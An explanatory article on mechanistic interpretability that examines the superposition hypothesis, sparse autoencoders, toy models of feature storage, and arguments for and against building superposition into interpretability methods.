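# Interpreting neural networks without assuming superposition

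## What superposition is and what it means not to assume it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A network's weights are millions or billions of unlabelled numbers, and reading them one by one explains very little, so researchers often start from what the weights produce. When a network processes an input, each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called the layer's activation vector. In a language model, a layer produces one activation vector for every token (a word or a piece of a word). Much interpretability work involves trying to break activation vectors into parts that a person can understand. An important difference between the methods for doing this is how many parts they allow for.

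### Features as directions

These parts are usually called features. A feature is a variable that the network is thought to represent or compute with, such as whether the text is in French. The field has no agreed stricter definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) and advised against settling on one too early.

Most methods add an assumption about format: each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, the space whose points are all the activation vectors a layer could produce. Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek (2023), in *Decomposing Activations into Features*, write the assumption as

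$$a = \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j f_j$$

Here $a$ is an activation vector with $d$ entries, the $f_j$ are $k$ feature directions (vectors of length one), and the coefficient $c_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ on this input. Their example is a vision model processing a picture of a dog. The activation vector might be the sum of a direction for dog fur in one part of the picture, a direction for a patch of grassy texture and a direction for part of a nose, each multiplied by its own coefficient. Only this weighted sum is linear, and whether a picture contains dog fur is still a complicated function of the pixels.

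A researcher can collect many activation vectors by running the network on many inputs, but the feature directions, the coefficients, and even $k$ are unknown. The difficulty of recovering them depends on how $k$ compares with $d$. If $k$ is at most $d$ and no feature direction is a linear combination of the others, each activation vector has exactly one set of coefficients once the directions are known. If $k$ is larger than $d$, each vector has infinitely many possible sets of coefficients, even when the directions are known. Typically any $d$ of the features can be combined to produce any vector, so the researcher needs some further condition to determine which features were present.

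### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The most convenient feature directions would be the neurons themselves. Each neuron corresponds to one entry of the activation vector, and so to one axis of activation space. In many layers, the network applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) to each entry separately, and this can push features to line up with the axes. Elsewhere, the axes have no special meaning. For example, Elhage and colleagues point out that one could multiply all the word embeddings by an invertible matrix and undo the change in the next set of weights. The network would compute the same outputs with entirely different axes.

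Even where the axes are special, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several unrelated things. Researchers observe polysemanticity by looking at which inputs activate a neuron.

Superposition is a hypothesis about why this happens. In its simplest form, it holds that the network represents more features than the layer has dimensions, so $k > d$. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so some of the feature directions must overlap. Under the hypothesis, they are almost perpendicular, and the overlap between any two is small. Even so, a readout along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every feature that overlaps with it, which researchers call interference. Interference stays low if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features are then rarely present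 in the same input.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026), a survey, gives an example with three features in two dimensions. The three feature directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is $-\tfrac{1}{2}$, and the features take only positive values. If only the first feature is present, with strength $t$, readouts along the three directions give $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. A ReLU sets the two negative readouts to zero, which recovers the feature values exactly. If all three features are present with equal strength, however, their vectors cancel and the activation vector is zero, the same as when none is present, so no readout can distinguish the two cases. Three features can therefore fit into two dimensions provided that they rarely occur together.

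Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Take a layer with two neurons and two features, and let the feature directions be $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. Each neuron responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. But there are as many dimensions as features, and the two directions are perpendicular, so a dot product with either one recovers its coefficient without error. The features are just rotated relative to the neurons. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) draws the same distinction between features that interfere with one another and features that merely don't line up with the neurons. Elhage and colleagues had earlier offered superposition as "one explanation" of polysemantic neurons, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) calls it "one hypothesised cause". Rotation is another, and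 there are more.

The word "superposition" has a looser and a stricter use. Elhage and colleagues use it to mean having more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues require that every feature in a set overlap with at least one other, and that a single decoder can recover each feature to within a stated tolerance. A set with fewer features than dimensions can meet both conditions, as long as its directions are not perpendicular. Comparing the number of features with the number of dimensions is more useful for classifying methods, because what a method can find depends primarily on how many directions it can return.

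### Where a sparse autoencoder builds the hypothesis in

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) presents dictionary learning as the natural approach if features are directions and outnumber the dimensions. Dictionary learning searches for a large set of directions such that every activation vector is approximately a sum of just a few of them. When there are more features than dimensions ($k > d$), a vector can be written in infinitely many ways, so the method adds a sparsity condition that favors using few features.

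The standard tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with an encoder and a decoder. Templeton and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, trained theirs on activation vectors from the middle layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The encoder computes an activation strength for each of $F$ units:

$$z_i(a) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(w_i^{\text{enc}} \cdot a + b_i^{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad i = 1, \dots, F$$

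The decoder rebuilds the activation vector from those strengths:

$$\hat{a} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} z_i(a)\, w_i^{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts all the weights $w$ and biases $b$ to make the following loss small on average over the data:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_a\left[\, \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} z_i(a)\, \lVert w_i^{\text{dec}} \rVert_2 \right]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases in proportion to the strength of each active unit and is scaled by a coefficient $\lambda$ that the researcher sets. The penalty includes the length of the decoder vector because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate, which would leave the reconstructions unchanged. Templeton and colleagues call the trained units "features".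 Other researchers prefer "latents", because it is an open question whether a given unit matches anything that the network uses.

Most of the autoencoder's design has nothing to do with superposition. The decoder is the linear feature model with a constant added. Principal component analysis, a much older technique that never returns more than $d$ directions, minimises the same reconstruction error. The superposition hypothesis enters through the choice of $F$ well above $d$ and the penalty that keeps most of the $F$ units inactive. Each of these needs the other. Suppose that $F$ is $2d$ and there is no penalty. For each neuron, one unit can then copy the positive part of its activation and another unit the negative part, so the autoencoder can reproduce every vector perfectly without explaining anything about it.

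Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, which is under 0.03 percent of the latents in the smallest SAE. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance of the activations. The researchers chose the number of latents in advance, so it is not a count of the model's features, and in the largest SAE roughly 65 percent of the latents were never active over a sample of 10 million tokens.

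Even when superposition is absent, the sparsity penalty can push an SAE to use its spare latents. Suppose two perpendicular features often occur together, each with strength 1. Two latents, one per feature, incur a penalty of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them can rebuild the same vector with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about 1.4. The penalty therefore favors using a spare latent for the combination, even in a layer where $k$ is smaller than $d$. The SAE may still be useful there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that dictionary learning can recover interpretable features in the absence of superposition, so interpretable latents are weak evidence that superposition was present.

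### Three groups of methods

The division of methods by the number of features they presuppose comes from a 2023 survey by Hänni and colleagues. They considered only unsupervised methods that work from activation data, and asked whether each is "easiest to make sense of" on the assumption that there are many features ($k$ at least $d$) or few ($k$ at most $d$). This criterion concerns the reasoning behind a method, so the method might still work when the assumption fails.

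On their account, methods built for many features and methods built for few use the same reasoning. Both look for a set of directions with a property that would be surprising unless those directions were the true features. For methods built for many features, of which the sparse autoencoder is the main example, the property is that every activation vector is a sparse combination of the directions. For methods built for few features, it is that a small set of directions can rebuild a very large number of activation vectors, at least approximately. Hänni and colleagues illustrate this with 2021 work by McGrath and others on AlphaZero, a game-playing program whose activation vectors had 256 entries for each square of the chessboard. McGrath and others collected 640,000 of these vectors and factorised them into combinations of only 36 directions, one of which tracked whether the opponent had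 developed diagonal moves.

Hänni and colleagues proposed experiments that could help show which assumption is right, but did not try to settle the question themselves. In one, a researcher would take a trained network, reset only the weights into and out of a single layer, and train those weights again. If few-feature methods found the same directions both times and sparse autoencoders did not, that would count in favour of the few-feature picture. The reverse result would count in favour of superposition. They also proposed a hybrid autoencoder that would allow for both pictures being partly correct, even within one layer. Some of its units, fewer than $d$, would be exempt from the sparsity penalty. These units might pick up a modest number of directions that are always in use, while the rest might pick up features in superposition.

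Some methods fit neither description, because they work whether or not there are more features than dimensions. These are the neutral methods, and the clearest case comes from outside the territory of the 2023 survey, since it decomposes the weights of a network and not its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix $W$ into a sum of simple pieces:

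$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each piece, or parameter subcomponent, is a rank-one matrix that measures how far the incoming vector points along $V_c$ and writes the result along $U_c$. A textbook factorisation never needs more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. Bushnaq and colleagues allow more so that the method can find mechanisms that operate on features in superposition, but they do not require the extra pieces to do anything. Training favours decompositions in which as few pieces as possible matter on any one input, and surplus pieces can become unused.

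Bushnaq and colleagues' method is neutral about how many mechanisms a network has, but it still assumes that a typical network does not use all of them on every input. They argue that a network could not otherwise be separated into functional units. Sparse autoencoders also assume that only a few parts matter at a time, but they add the assumption that those parts outnumber the dimensions.

### Declining to assume is not denying

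A researcher can use a few-feature method without believing that the network has few features. Principal component analysis of a layer with 1,000 dimensions returns at most 1,000 directions, whether the network represents 50 features there or 50,000, so its output is not evidence against superposition. If superposition is present, as Shi and colleagues observe, such a method has too few directions to give each feature its own. Some of the directions it returns will then be mixtures of features, though these may be good enough for the researcher's purpose.

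Several of the people who develop neutral methods think that superposition is real. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), an earlier paper on splitting weights, included a small artificial network with features in superposition among its test cases, aiming to recover one rank-one component for each feature. The best-known proponents of the superposition hypothesis, Elhage and colleagues, don't claim that it holds everywhere. They expect representations that can be broken into features, and features that are directions, to be widespread. But they list the absence of superposition among the properties that occur only sometimes, so a few-feature method could be the right one for some layers.

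"Superposition-agnostic" is a convenient description of the few-feature and neutral methods taken together, but it is not an established label. Hänni and colleagues refer only to many features or few features. Shi and colleagues sort methods by what they try to recover, into four families: probes for a property named in advance, dictionaries of directions, sparse replacements for parts of the network, and decompositions of the weights. None of these families is defined by whether its methods avoid assuming superposition.

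## The case for assuming superposition

Superposition has become the standard explanation of polysemantic neurons, and *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes it as "widely accepted". The case for it starts with an argument about data and geometry. Researchers have confirmed this argument in small artificial networks whose features they chose themselves. The evidence from real language models is harder to interpret because most of it comes from sparse autoencoders, which assume superposition by design.

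### Many concepts, few of them at a time

A language model could use an enormous number of features, but almost all of them are irrelevant to any given token. As Elhage and colleagues point out, most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King and aren't part of a clause describing music. Likewise, most positions in an image contain no curve or dog's head. If a layer with 1,000 dimensions gave each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others, it could represent only 1,000 features, and most of those directions would be unused on a typical input.

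Letting the directions overlap slightly makes room for many more. For any fixed limit on the overlap, the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $d$. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a classical result about how small the overlaps can be. Among $k$ vectors of length one, with $k$ larger than $d$, at least one pair must have a dot product whose size is at least

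$$\kappa = \sqrt{\frac{k-d}{d(k-1)}}$$

For 1,000 dimensions, this minimum is 0.030 with 10,000 directions and 0.0315 (an angle of about 88 degrees) with 100,000. Multiplying the number of features by ten therefore hardly changes the minimum overlap. However, every pair can meet the bound exactly only if there are at most $d(d+1)/2$ directions, or about 500,000 here. Beyond that, some pairs have to be closer together.

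The overlaps between feature directions cause interference, and the amount depends on how many features are present at once. If the directions are spread evenly through the $d$-dimensional space, the squared dot product of two of them averages about $1/d$. Suppose that $s$ other features are present, each with strength 1, and that their overlaps are as often negative as positive. A readout of one feature then picks up interference of typical size $\sqrt{s/d}$. With 1,000 dimensions and ten other features present, this is 0.1, which is small compared with the feature's own strength of 1. With 500 present, it is about 0.7, and the readout is nearly useless. The formula does not depend on the total number of features, so on this argument a layer can store a very large number of them as long as few are present together.

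Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse vectors from a small number of measurements, makes this argument more exact. According to Shi and colleagues, a suitable search for sparse solutions can recover $s$ active features out of $k$ from a layer whose width is proportional to $s \log(k/s)$. A single linear readout that must work for every combination of $s$ features needs a width that grows nearly as $s^2$. For a fixed $s$, both widths grow only logarithmically with $k$.

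A network also has to compute with its features, which requires a wider layer than storing them does. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit for certain families of true-or-false tasks. Under their assumptions, a layer of width $d$ can compute at most on the order of $d^2/\log d$ features, though it could store exponentially many. This is only an upper limit, but it is far above $d$.

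### A network small enough to check

Elhage and colleagues tested the argument on networks small enough to inspect completely. The input to each network is a list $x$ of $k$ feature values. Each value is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance. The network compresses the list into a hidden vector $h$ with only $d$ entries, and then computes a reconstruction $x'$:

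$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction in which the network stores feature $i$. Its length is close to 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 if it does not, and the dot products between columns give the overlaps. Training adjusts $W$ and the biases $b$ to minimise

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x_i')^2$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ counts.

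With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how sparse they were. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three, much as principal component analysis would. At 80 percent sparsity, it stored the four most important features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and dropped the fifth. At 90 percent, it stored all five in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. In larger networks, with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features overlapped first, and the most important ones overlapped only as the data became sparser.

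The ReLU is essential to this. Without it, Elhage and colleagues showed, the loss behaves roughly like

$$\sum_i I_i\left(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\right)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

The first sum falls as more features get directions of full length. The second rises with every overlap, and in a linear network it always outweighs the benefit of representing an extra feature. Now put the ReLU back, and consider an input on which only feature $i$ is present, with strength 1. The second sum becomes

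$$\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i + b_j)^2$$

A negative overlap now causes no error, as in the earlier example of three features in a plane. A small positive overlap causes no error either if the bias is negative enough to cancel it, although a negative bias also lowers the readout when the feature is present. Inputs with several features are still a problem, but they become rare as sparsity increases.

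Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case exactly, with two features and one dimension. Each feature is present independently with probability $p$, and has the value 1 when present. If the network uses its dimension for the first feature and always treats the second as absent, the average squared error is $p$. It could instead store the two in opposite directions, as $h = x_1 - x_2$, and read them off as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. This fails only when both are present and cancel out, so the average squared error is $2p^2$. If each feature is present 1 percent of the time, sharing the dimension reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. A linear readout from the shared dimension can explain only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

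Elhage and colleagues trained many networks of this size while varying the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. Depending on both, the networks dropped the second feature, gave it the dimension to itself, or stored it opposite the first. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp. In another experiment, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the average number of dimensions per stored feature stayed at one half over a wide range of sparsities, as it would if features were stored in opposite pairs. Individual features took up other specific fractions of a dimension, such as 2/3 in triangles and 2/5 in pentagons. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that these tidy shapes were partly peculiar to the toy model.

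These experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition, and the overlaps are visible in $W$ without an autoencoder. But Elhage and colleagues chose to make the features sparse and more numerous than the dimensions, and they trained the network to reconstruct all of them. Developers train language models to predict the next token, and nobody knows how many features that takes. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

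### Interpretable latents in language models

If a language model is like the toy model, a sparse autoencoder should be able to find more directions with a single meaning than the layer has dimensions. Two groups reported such results in autumn 2023.

The first, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, studied two small models from the open Pythia family in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. To score each latent's interpretability automatically, they had a language model read text samples that activated it, describe what the samples had in common, and use the description to predict the latent's activation on other text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. SAEs with twice as many latents as dimensions scored well above single neurons, random directions, principal components and directions from independent component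 analysis, which looks for statistically independent parts. The advantage was largest in the early layers. By layer 4, independent component analysis did about as well, and in the final layer the SAE had almost no lead.

Cunningham and colleagues also studied how the models complete sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", where the answer is a name mentioned earlier. They edited the activation vectors to bring the model's predictions close to those it made for a different name. This took fewer edits with SAE latents than with principal components. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so sparsity clearly matters. It is less clear that the number of directions matters, because principal component analysis differs from an SAE in both sparsity and the number of directions.

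The second group had first tried to eliminate superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, yet individual neurons were still polysemantic, because responding to several features can lower the loss. Suppose that four mutually exclusive features each predict a different next token, and that the model has a single neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, or about 0.82. If it responds to two, the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. Some of the main proponents of the superposition hypothesis had therefore found a cause of polysemantic neurons other than superposition and rotation.

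Bricken and colleagues then turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They studied a language model with one layer of 512 neurons, one of which responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors, and examined one with 4,096 latents in detail. They argue that its typical latent is interpretable, and they found similar latents in different models. They preferred SAEs to more powerful dictionary learning algorithms because a powerful algorithm might extract features that the network itself cannot access, whereas an SAE's encoder is much like an ordinary network layer. But they used more latents than neurons because they already believed that the layer was probably in superposition. They took no position on whether the model is made of features or whether features are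 a convenient description after the fact.

In 2024, the Claude 3 Sonnet study extended the approach to a commercial model. Templeton and colleagues found latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science and errors in code. Many latents responded to the same idea in several languages and in images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. Changing a latent's strength altered the model's output in ways that fitted the latent's interpretation. Rarer concepts also appeared to require systematically larger SAEs to have a latent of their own, as one would expect if the model stored a long tail of rare features.

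All this fits the hypothesis well, but it does not establish how many features the model has. Even without the inactive latents, the count depends on the size of the SAE. The three SAEs had about 1 million, 2.7 million and 11.7 million working latents. The interpretability of individual latents is not decisive either. In an experiment cited by Shi and colleagues, SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained SAEs on several evaluations. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they lack rigorous methods for checking whether their latents faithfully capture the model's computations.

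### Counting features with an autoencoder

A more direct approach is to measure superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, train an SAE on a layer and work out each latent's share $p_i$ of the total activation over many inputs. From these shares, they compute a number of "effective features":

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

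Ten latents with equal shares give $F = 10$, while a single latent that accounts for nearly all the activation gives a value near 1. If $F$ exceeds the number of neurons, they conclude that the layer is in superposition.

Researchers have checked the measure on 100 toy models that each squeezed 20 features through five neurons. It had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values computed directly from the weights. The measure does not always indicate superposition. Bereska and colleagues studied small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) that reverse or sort a short sequence. In the reversal network, they found about 12 effective features in 45 dimensions. They then compressed the network, and once it had fewer dimensions than effective features, the number of effective features fell and performance eventually collapsed, without superposition ever appearing. They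 think this is probably because these tasks need much the same features on every input, so the features are not sparse. This agrees with the toy model and means that the case for superposition depends on the task.

For a language model, though, using this measure means assuming much of what it is meant to establish. $F$ cannot exceed the number of latents, which the researcher chooses, so only an SAE with more latents than neurons can indicate superposition. The count then depends on how strongly the SAE is penalized for using the extra latents. In a network with 64 neurons, Bereska and colleagues found that with a weak sparsity penalty, the count kept growing as they enlarged the SAE, because the SAE split single features into spurious finer ones. A stronger penalty made the count level off, and a very strong one suppressed the features entirely. They could tell which setting was reasonable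 because they had chosen an artificial task with a known limit on the number of meaningful features. No such limit is known for English text. Their count for one layer of the smallest Pythia model is also uncertain because the text gives 5,600 effective features, while a figure caption gives 10,000, about 20 times the number of neurons.

A method that can find at most as many features as there are neurons can't test whether a network uses superposition. Bereska and colleagues tried to correct for features split across several latents by analysing which latents occur together, using the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix. They found that this could never reveal superposition, because the rank of the matrix is at most the number of neurons.

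Bereska and colleagues recommend using their measure to compare networks under identical SAE settings, not as a literal count. They used it this way to test a suggestion by Elhage and colleagues that overlapping features make networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. If so, training a network to resist such inputs should reduce superposition. This training cut the number of effective features by up to 60 percent in image classifiers with ten classes, but increased it in classifiers with only two, in some cases doubling it. The simple version of the prediction is therefore wrong, at least by this measure.

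### Evidence from the weights

Superposition should also affect a network's weights. If two layers store overlapping features, the effective connection from a feature in one to a feature in the next will include accidental contributions from the overlaps. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these contributions interference weights. These weights are real, but they don't help the network and may make its predictions worse.

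Olah and colleagues returned to the toy model, this time with 100 features in 20 dimensions, and treated $W^\top W$ as a table of connections between features. They removed each connection and measured the change in the loss to find out which ones were useful. They also trained a second network from a different random start and compared the two tables. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

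Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in 2023, in the weights that connect latents to next-token predictions in two separately trained language models. The resemblance suggests that real models have interference weights too. If they do, finding the right features would not be enough to understand a network, because many of the connections between features would be noise. Discarding the small weights would not solve this, because the useful and accidental weights overlapped in size for a latent that responds to base64, a way of encoding data as text.

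The resemblance is fairly weak evidence for superposition. Olah and colleagues stopped training their toy networks early because this gave a better match to the language model, so the match is partly a result of their choices. The comparison also relies on an SAE to supply the language model's latents. The researchers describe their note as very preliminary and ask readers to hold all its claims with low confidence.

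The best evidence from real language models that doesn't depend on an autoencoder concerns scaling laws, the regular decline in a model's loss as its size increases. Liu and colleagues began with a version of the toy model in which they controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the weights. With little superposition, the network stores only the most common features perfectly, and the loss comes from the features it leaves out. How quickly the loss falls as the network gets wider then depends on how common those features are. With strong superposition, the network stores every feature, and the loss comes from interference. The squared overlaps average about $1/d$, so the loss is also proportional to $1/d$ for a wide range of feature frequencies.

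They then looked at four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Here they treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. Its direction is the corresponding row of the output matrix, which the model uses to compute a score for each possible next token. The mean squared overlap between rows was roughly $1/d$. They fitted the loss with

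$$L = \frac{C}{d^{\alpha}} + L_0$$

where $L_0$ is the part that does not depend on the model's size, and found $\alpha = 0.91 \pm 0.04$. Published results for the Chinchilla models implied a similar value, $0.88 \pm 0.06$. Strong superposition predicts an exponent of 1. Token frequencies also follow a power law, with an exponent close to 1, and in the toy model without superposition this would put $\alpha$ near zero.

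Liu and colleagues take the evidence beyond toy models, although partly by choosing features whose number is already known. A vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens cannot fit into a few thousand dimensions without overlap unless the rows for rare tokens shrink to almost zero. They conclude from the rows' lengths and overlaps that this shrinking does not happen, which is informative about the output layer. The $1/d$ pattern is less informative, since random directions would have the same average squared overlap.

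The loss exponent could have other explanations. Liu and colleagues mention a rival model that also predicts a loss inversely proportional to width, because wider networks average out more noise, though they think it applies mainly to networks with more parameters than necessary. Their own toy model omits the processing in a transformer's layers, which also contributes to the loss, so to explain the measured exponent they have to assume that this contribution shrinks at a similar rate. They did not establish why language models would end up in strong superposition. They also counted only tokens as features, which leaves open how many concepts a model represents in its middle layers.

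## The case against building superposition into the method

Even if superposition is real, it may explain only some polysemantic neurons, or it may not account for some of the structure that the network relies on. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) make assumptions besides superposition, and these can fail even in a layer that has superposition.

### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

The simplest alternative to superposition is that the features are only rotated or skewed relative to the neurons. In that case, unlike under superposition, some invertible matrix turns the neuron activations into feature values, and a few-feature method might find it.

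One reason for the mismatch is that some computations call for mixtures. Suppose that a layer of ReLU neurons has to multiply two numbers, $x$ and $y$. It cannot multiply them directly, but it can approximate a square by adding up straight-line pieces, and

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}$$

If a layer represents two numbers, $x$ and $y$, a natural solution is to have some neurons respond to $x+y$ and others to $x-y$. A neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)$ is active when either number is large. A researcher who varied $x$ and $y$ separately would call it polysemantic, even though the layer represents only those two numbers.

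One could object that $x+y$ is the real feature here, and that the researcher didn't think of it. This may happen with other neurons too. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics might see that a neuron tracking the entropy of a gas responds both to heating and to the mixing of two gases. They might conclude that the neuron represents two unrelated things, because they don't know of the single quantity it tracks.

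Features can also end up misaligned with neurons by accident during training. Training tends to align features with ReLU neurons mainly because features that share neurons cause errors when they are present together. Sparse features are rarely present together, so these errors have little effect on training. The sparsity that makes superposition possible therefore also makes it easier for polysemantic neurons to arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues found that polysemantic neurons also arose in their models with one active neuron at a time, because responding to several features lowered the loss.

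Other explanations give up the idea that features are directions. A network might use the length of an activation vector as well as its direction. In the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, scaling up one layer's activations leaves their direction unchanged but changes the meaning of the activations in later layers. A neuron could then represent one thing when it is weakly active and another when it is strongly active.

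A network could also store information in combinations of neurons, with no direction for any single item. For example, three on-off neurons could give each of eight memorised facts its own pattern, like a binary number, and each neuron would be on for four unrelated facts. If every pattern counted as a feature, the list of features might be no shorter than the list of facts, since 20 neurons have more than a million patterns. Codes like this appear in proofs about how much a network of a given size can memorise. They often need extremely large or precise weights, so ordinary training probably doesn't produce them, except perhaps when a network has to memorise a lot of random data.

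Even so, superposition may well cause a large share of polysemantic neurons. The neurons in the multiplication example respond to related quantities, whereas the neuron Bricken and colleagues found responds to unrelated kinds of text. An accidental rotation could produce such a neuron, but then 512 features would have to be enough for everything that layer does. Researchers can also often read a concept from a language model's activation vector with a weighted sum, or change the model's behaviour by adding a direction, which would be surprising if most features were not directions.

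### The arrangement of feature directions

*SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024), a note from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that it matters which features are neighbours. It should not matter much if feature directions overlap only for lack of room.

Suppose that SAEs worked perfectly, so that a researcher could describe in words what each of 100 million latents responds to, and how strongly. A second researcher uses this description to build a new activation space, giving each feature a random direction almost perpendicular to the others. If superposition fully explained how the network's activations are structured, the new space would be as useful to a network as the old one. Apollo Research expects it to contain much less of the information the network needs. The first researcher could fix this by also sending the SAE's decoder weights,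 but those are another large table of unexplained numbers.

The clearest evidence comes from Engels and others, who found that language models represent the days of the week in order around a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced, neighbouring days are 51 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.62, so they are far from perpendicular. Superposition can allow large overlaps between features that rarely occur together, but it would allow any of the 360 possible orders around the circle (not counting rotations and reflections) equally well. The calendar order is useful because counting forward two days is then the same rotation whichever day one starts from. Small networks trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clocks) do use circles in this way.

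Circles may be the easy cases, since they lie in a plane and are simple to plot, and researchers already knew from the modular addition work to look for them. Apollo Research suspects that meaningful arrangements are everywhere and points to two other signs. The first is that when researchers enlarge an SAE, several narrower latents often replace a broad one, which is called feature splitting, and the latents' positions are closely related to their meanings. The second is that SAE latents show a lot of structure when plotted with UMAP, a technique that draws high-dimensional points on a flat map while trying to keep neighbours together. Randomly placed directions would produce a formless cloud.

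The note also offers a reason why SAEs might find interpretable latents in a space that is not built from feature directions. Suppose every sentence on the internet is a point in a space, and sentences with similar meanings are close together. A sentence about blue boats would be near sentences about other blue things and near sentences about boats. A clustering algorithm would find easily interpretable "blue" and "boat" clusters, but these would result from how the space is organised, not explain it. If training an SAE is similar to clustering, its latents could be interpretable for the same reason.

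In a later review published with the note, the reviewer accepted its main point but objected to the concession that a more sophisticated version of the hypothesis might specify the correlations between features. According to the reviewer, this concedes the whole argument, because a full set of correlations is nearly equivalent to the directions themselves. The reviewer is probably right that superposition plus correlations could describe the arrangement, but that description would explain little, since a table of correlations between 100 million features has about five thousand trillion entries.

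Apollo Research argues that a list of separate latents leaves something out. Even if that is right, a layer may still have more features than dimensions. The argument is a reason to look for groups of directions, such as the plane that contains the weekdays, but not to expect fewer directions.

### What each autoencoder can pick out

SAEs come in several designs, and they differ in the kinds of concept they can isolate. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, traced these differences to the encoder. Let $v$ be the list of the encoder's weighted sums, one for each latent. Most designs replace $v$ with the closest point in some set $S$ of permitted lists:

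$$\Pi_S(v) = \arg\min_{\pi \in S} \lVert \pi - v \rVert_2^2$$

For the ReLU encoder, $S$ contains every list without negative numbers. A TopK encoder keeps only the $k$ largest values, so $S$ contains every list with no negative numbers and at most $k$ nonzero ones. A JumpReLU encoder sets each value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, and writing it down takes slightly more than one projection.

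The choice of encoder determines the shape of the region in which a latent is active. With ReLU or JumpReLU, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. For a latent to respond to one concept and nothing else, a flat boundary must therefore separate that concept's activation vectors from all the others. Suppose three concepts share a direction and differ only in strength, at 1, 2 and 3. No flat boundary separates the middle concept from both others. Extra latents don't help, because each has the same kind of region. Real networks may contain such concepts. Hindupur and colleagues cite "onion" features, found by Csordás and others, which depend on the magnitude of the activation vector.

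TopK latents compete with one another, so their regions are more flexible. These regions resemble pyramids that widen away from a point, which suits concepts that differ in angle. But a TopK encoder uses the same number of latents on every input, which is a poor match if some concepts need more dimensions than others. There is evidence that truth can be a single direction in a language model, while the weekdays occupy two dimensions, and refusing a request may involve several.

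Hindupur and colleagues call this relationship a duality, in which each encoder implies an arrangement of concepts that suits it and each arrangement implies a suitable encoder. To test it, they first generated clusters of points in two dimensions, each standing for a concept. Clusters far from the origin were easy to separate with a straight line, but those nearer to it were not. They scored each latent with the F1 score, which equals 1 if the latent is active on every point of a cluster and on no others. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1 on a separable cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on one that was not. TopK latents scored fairly poorly on both.

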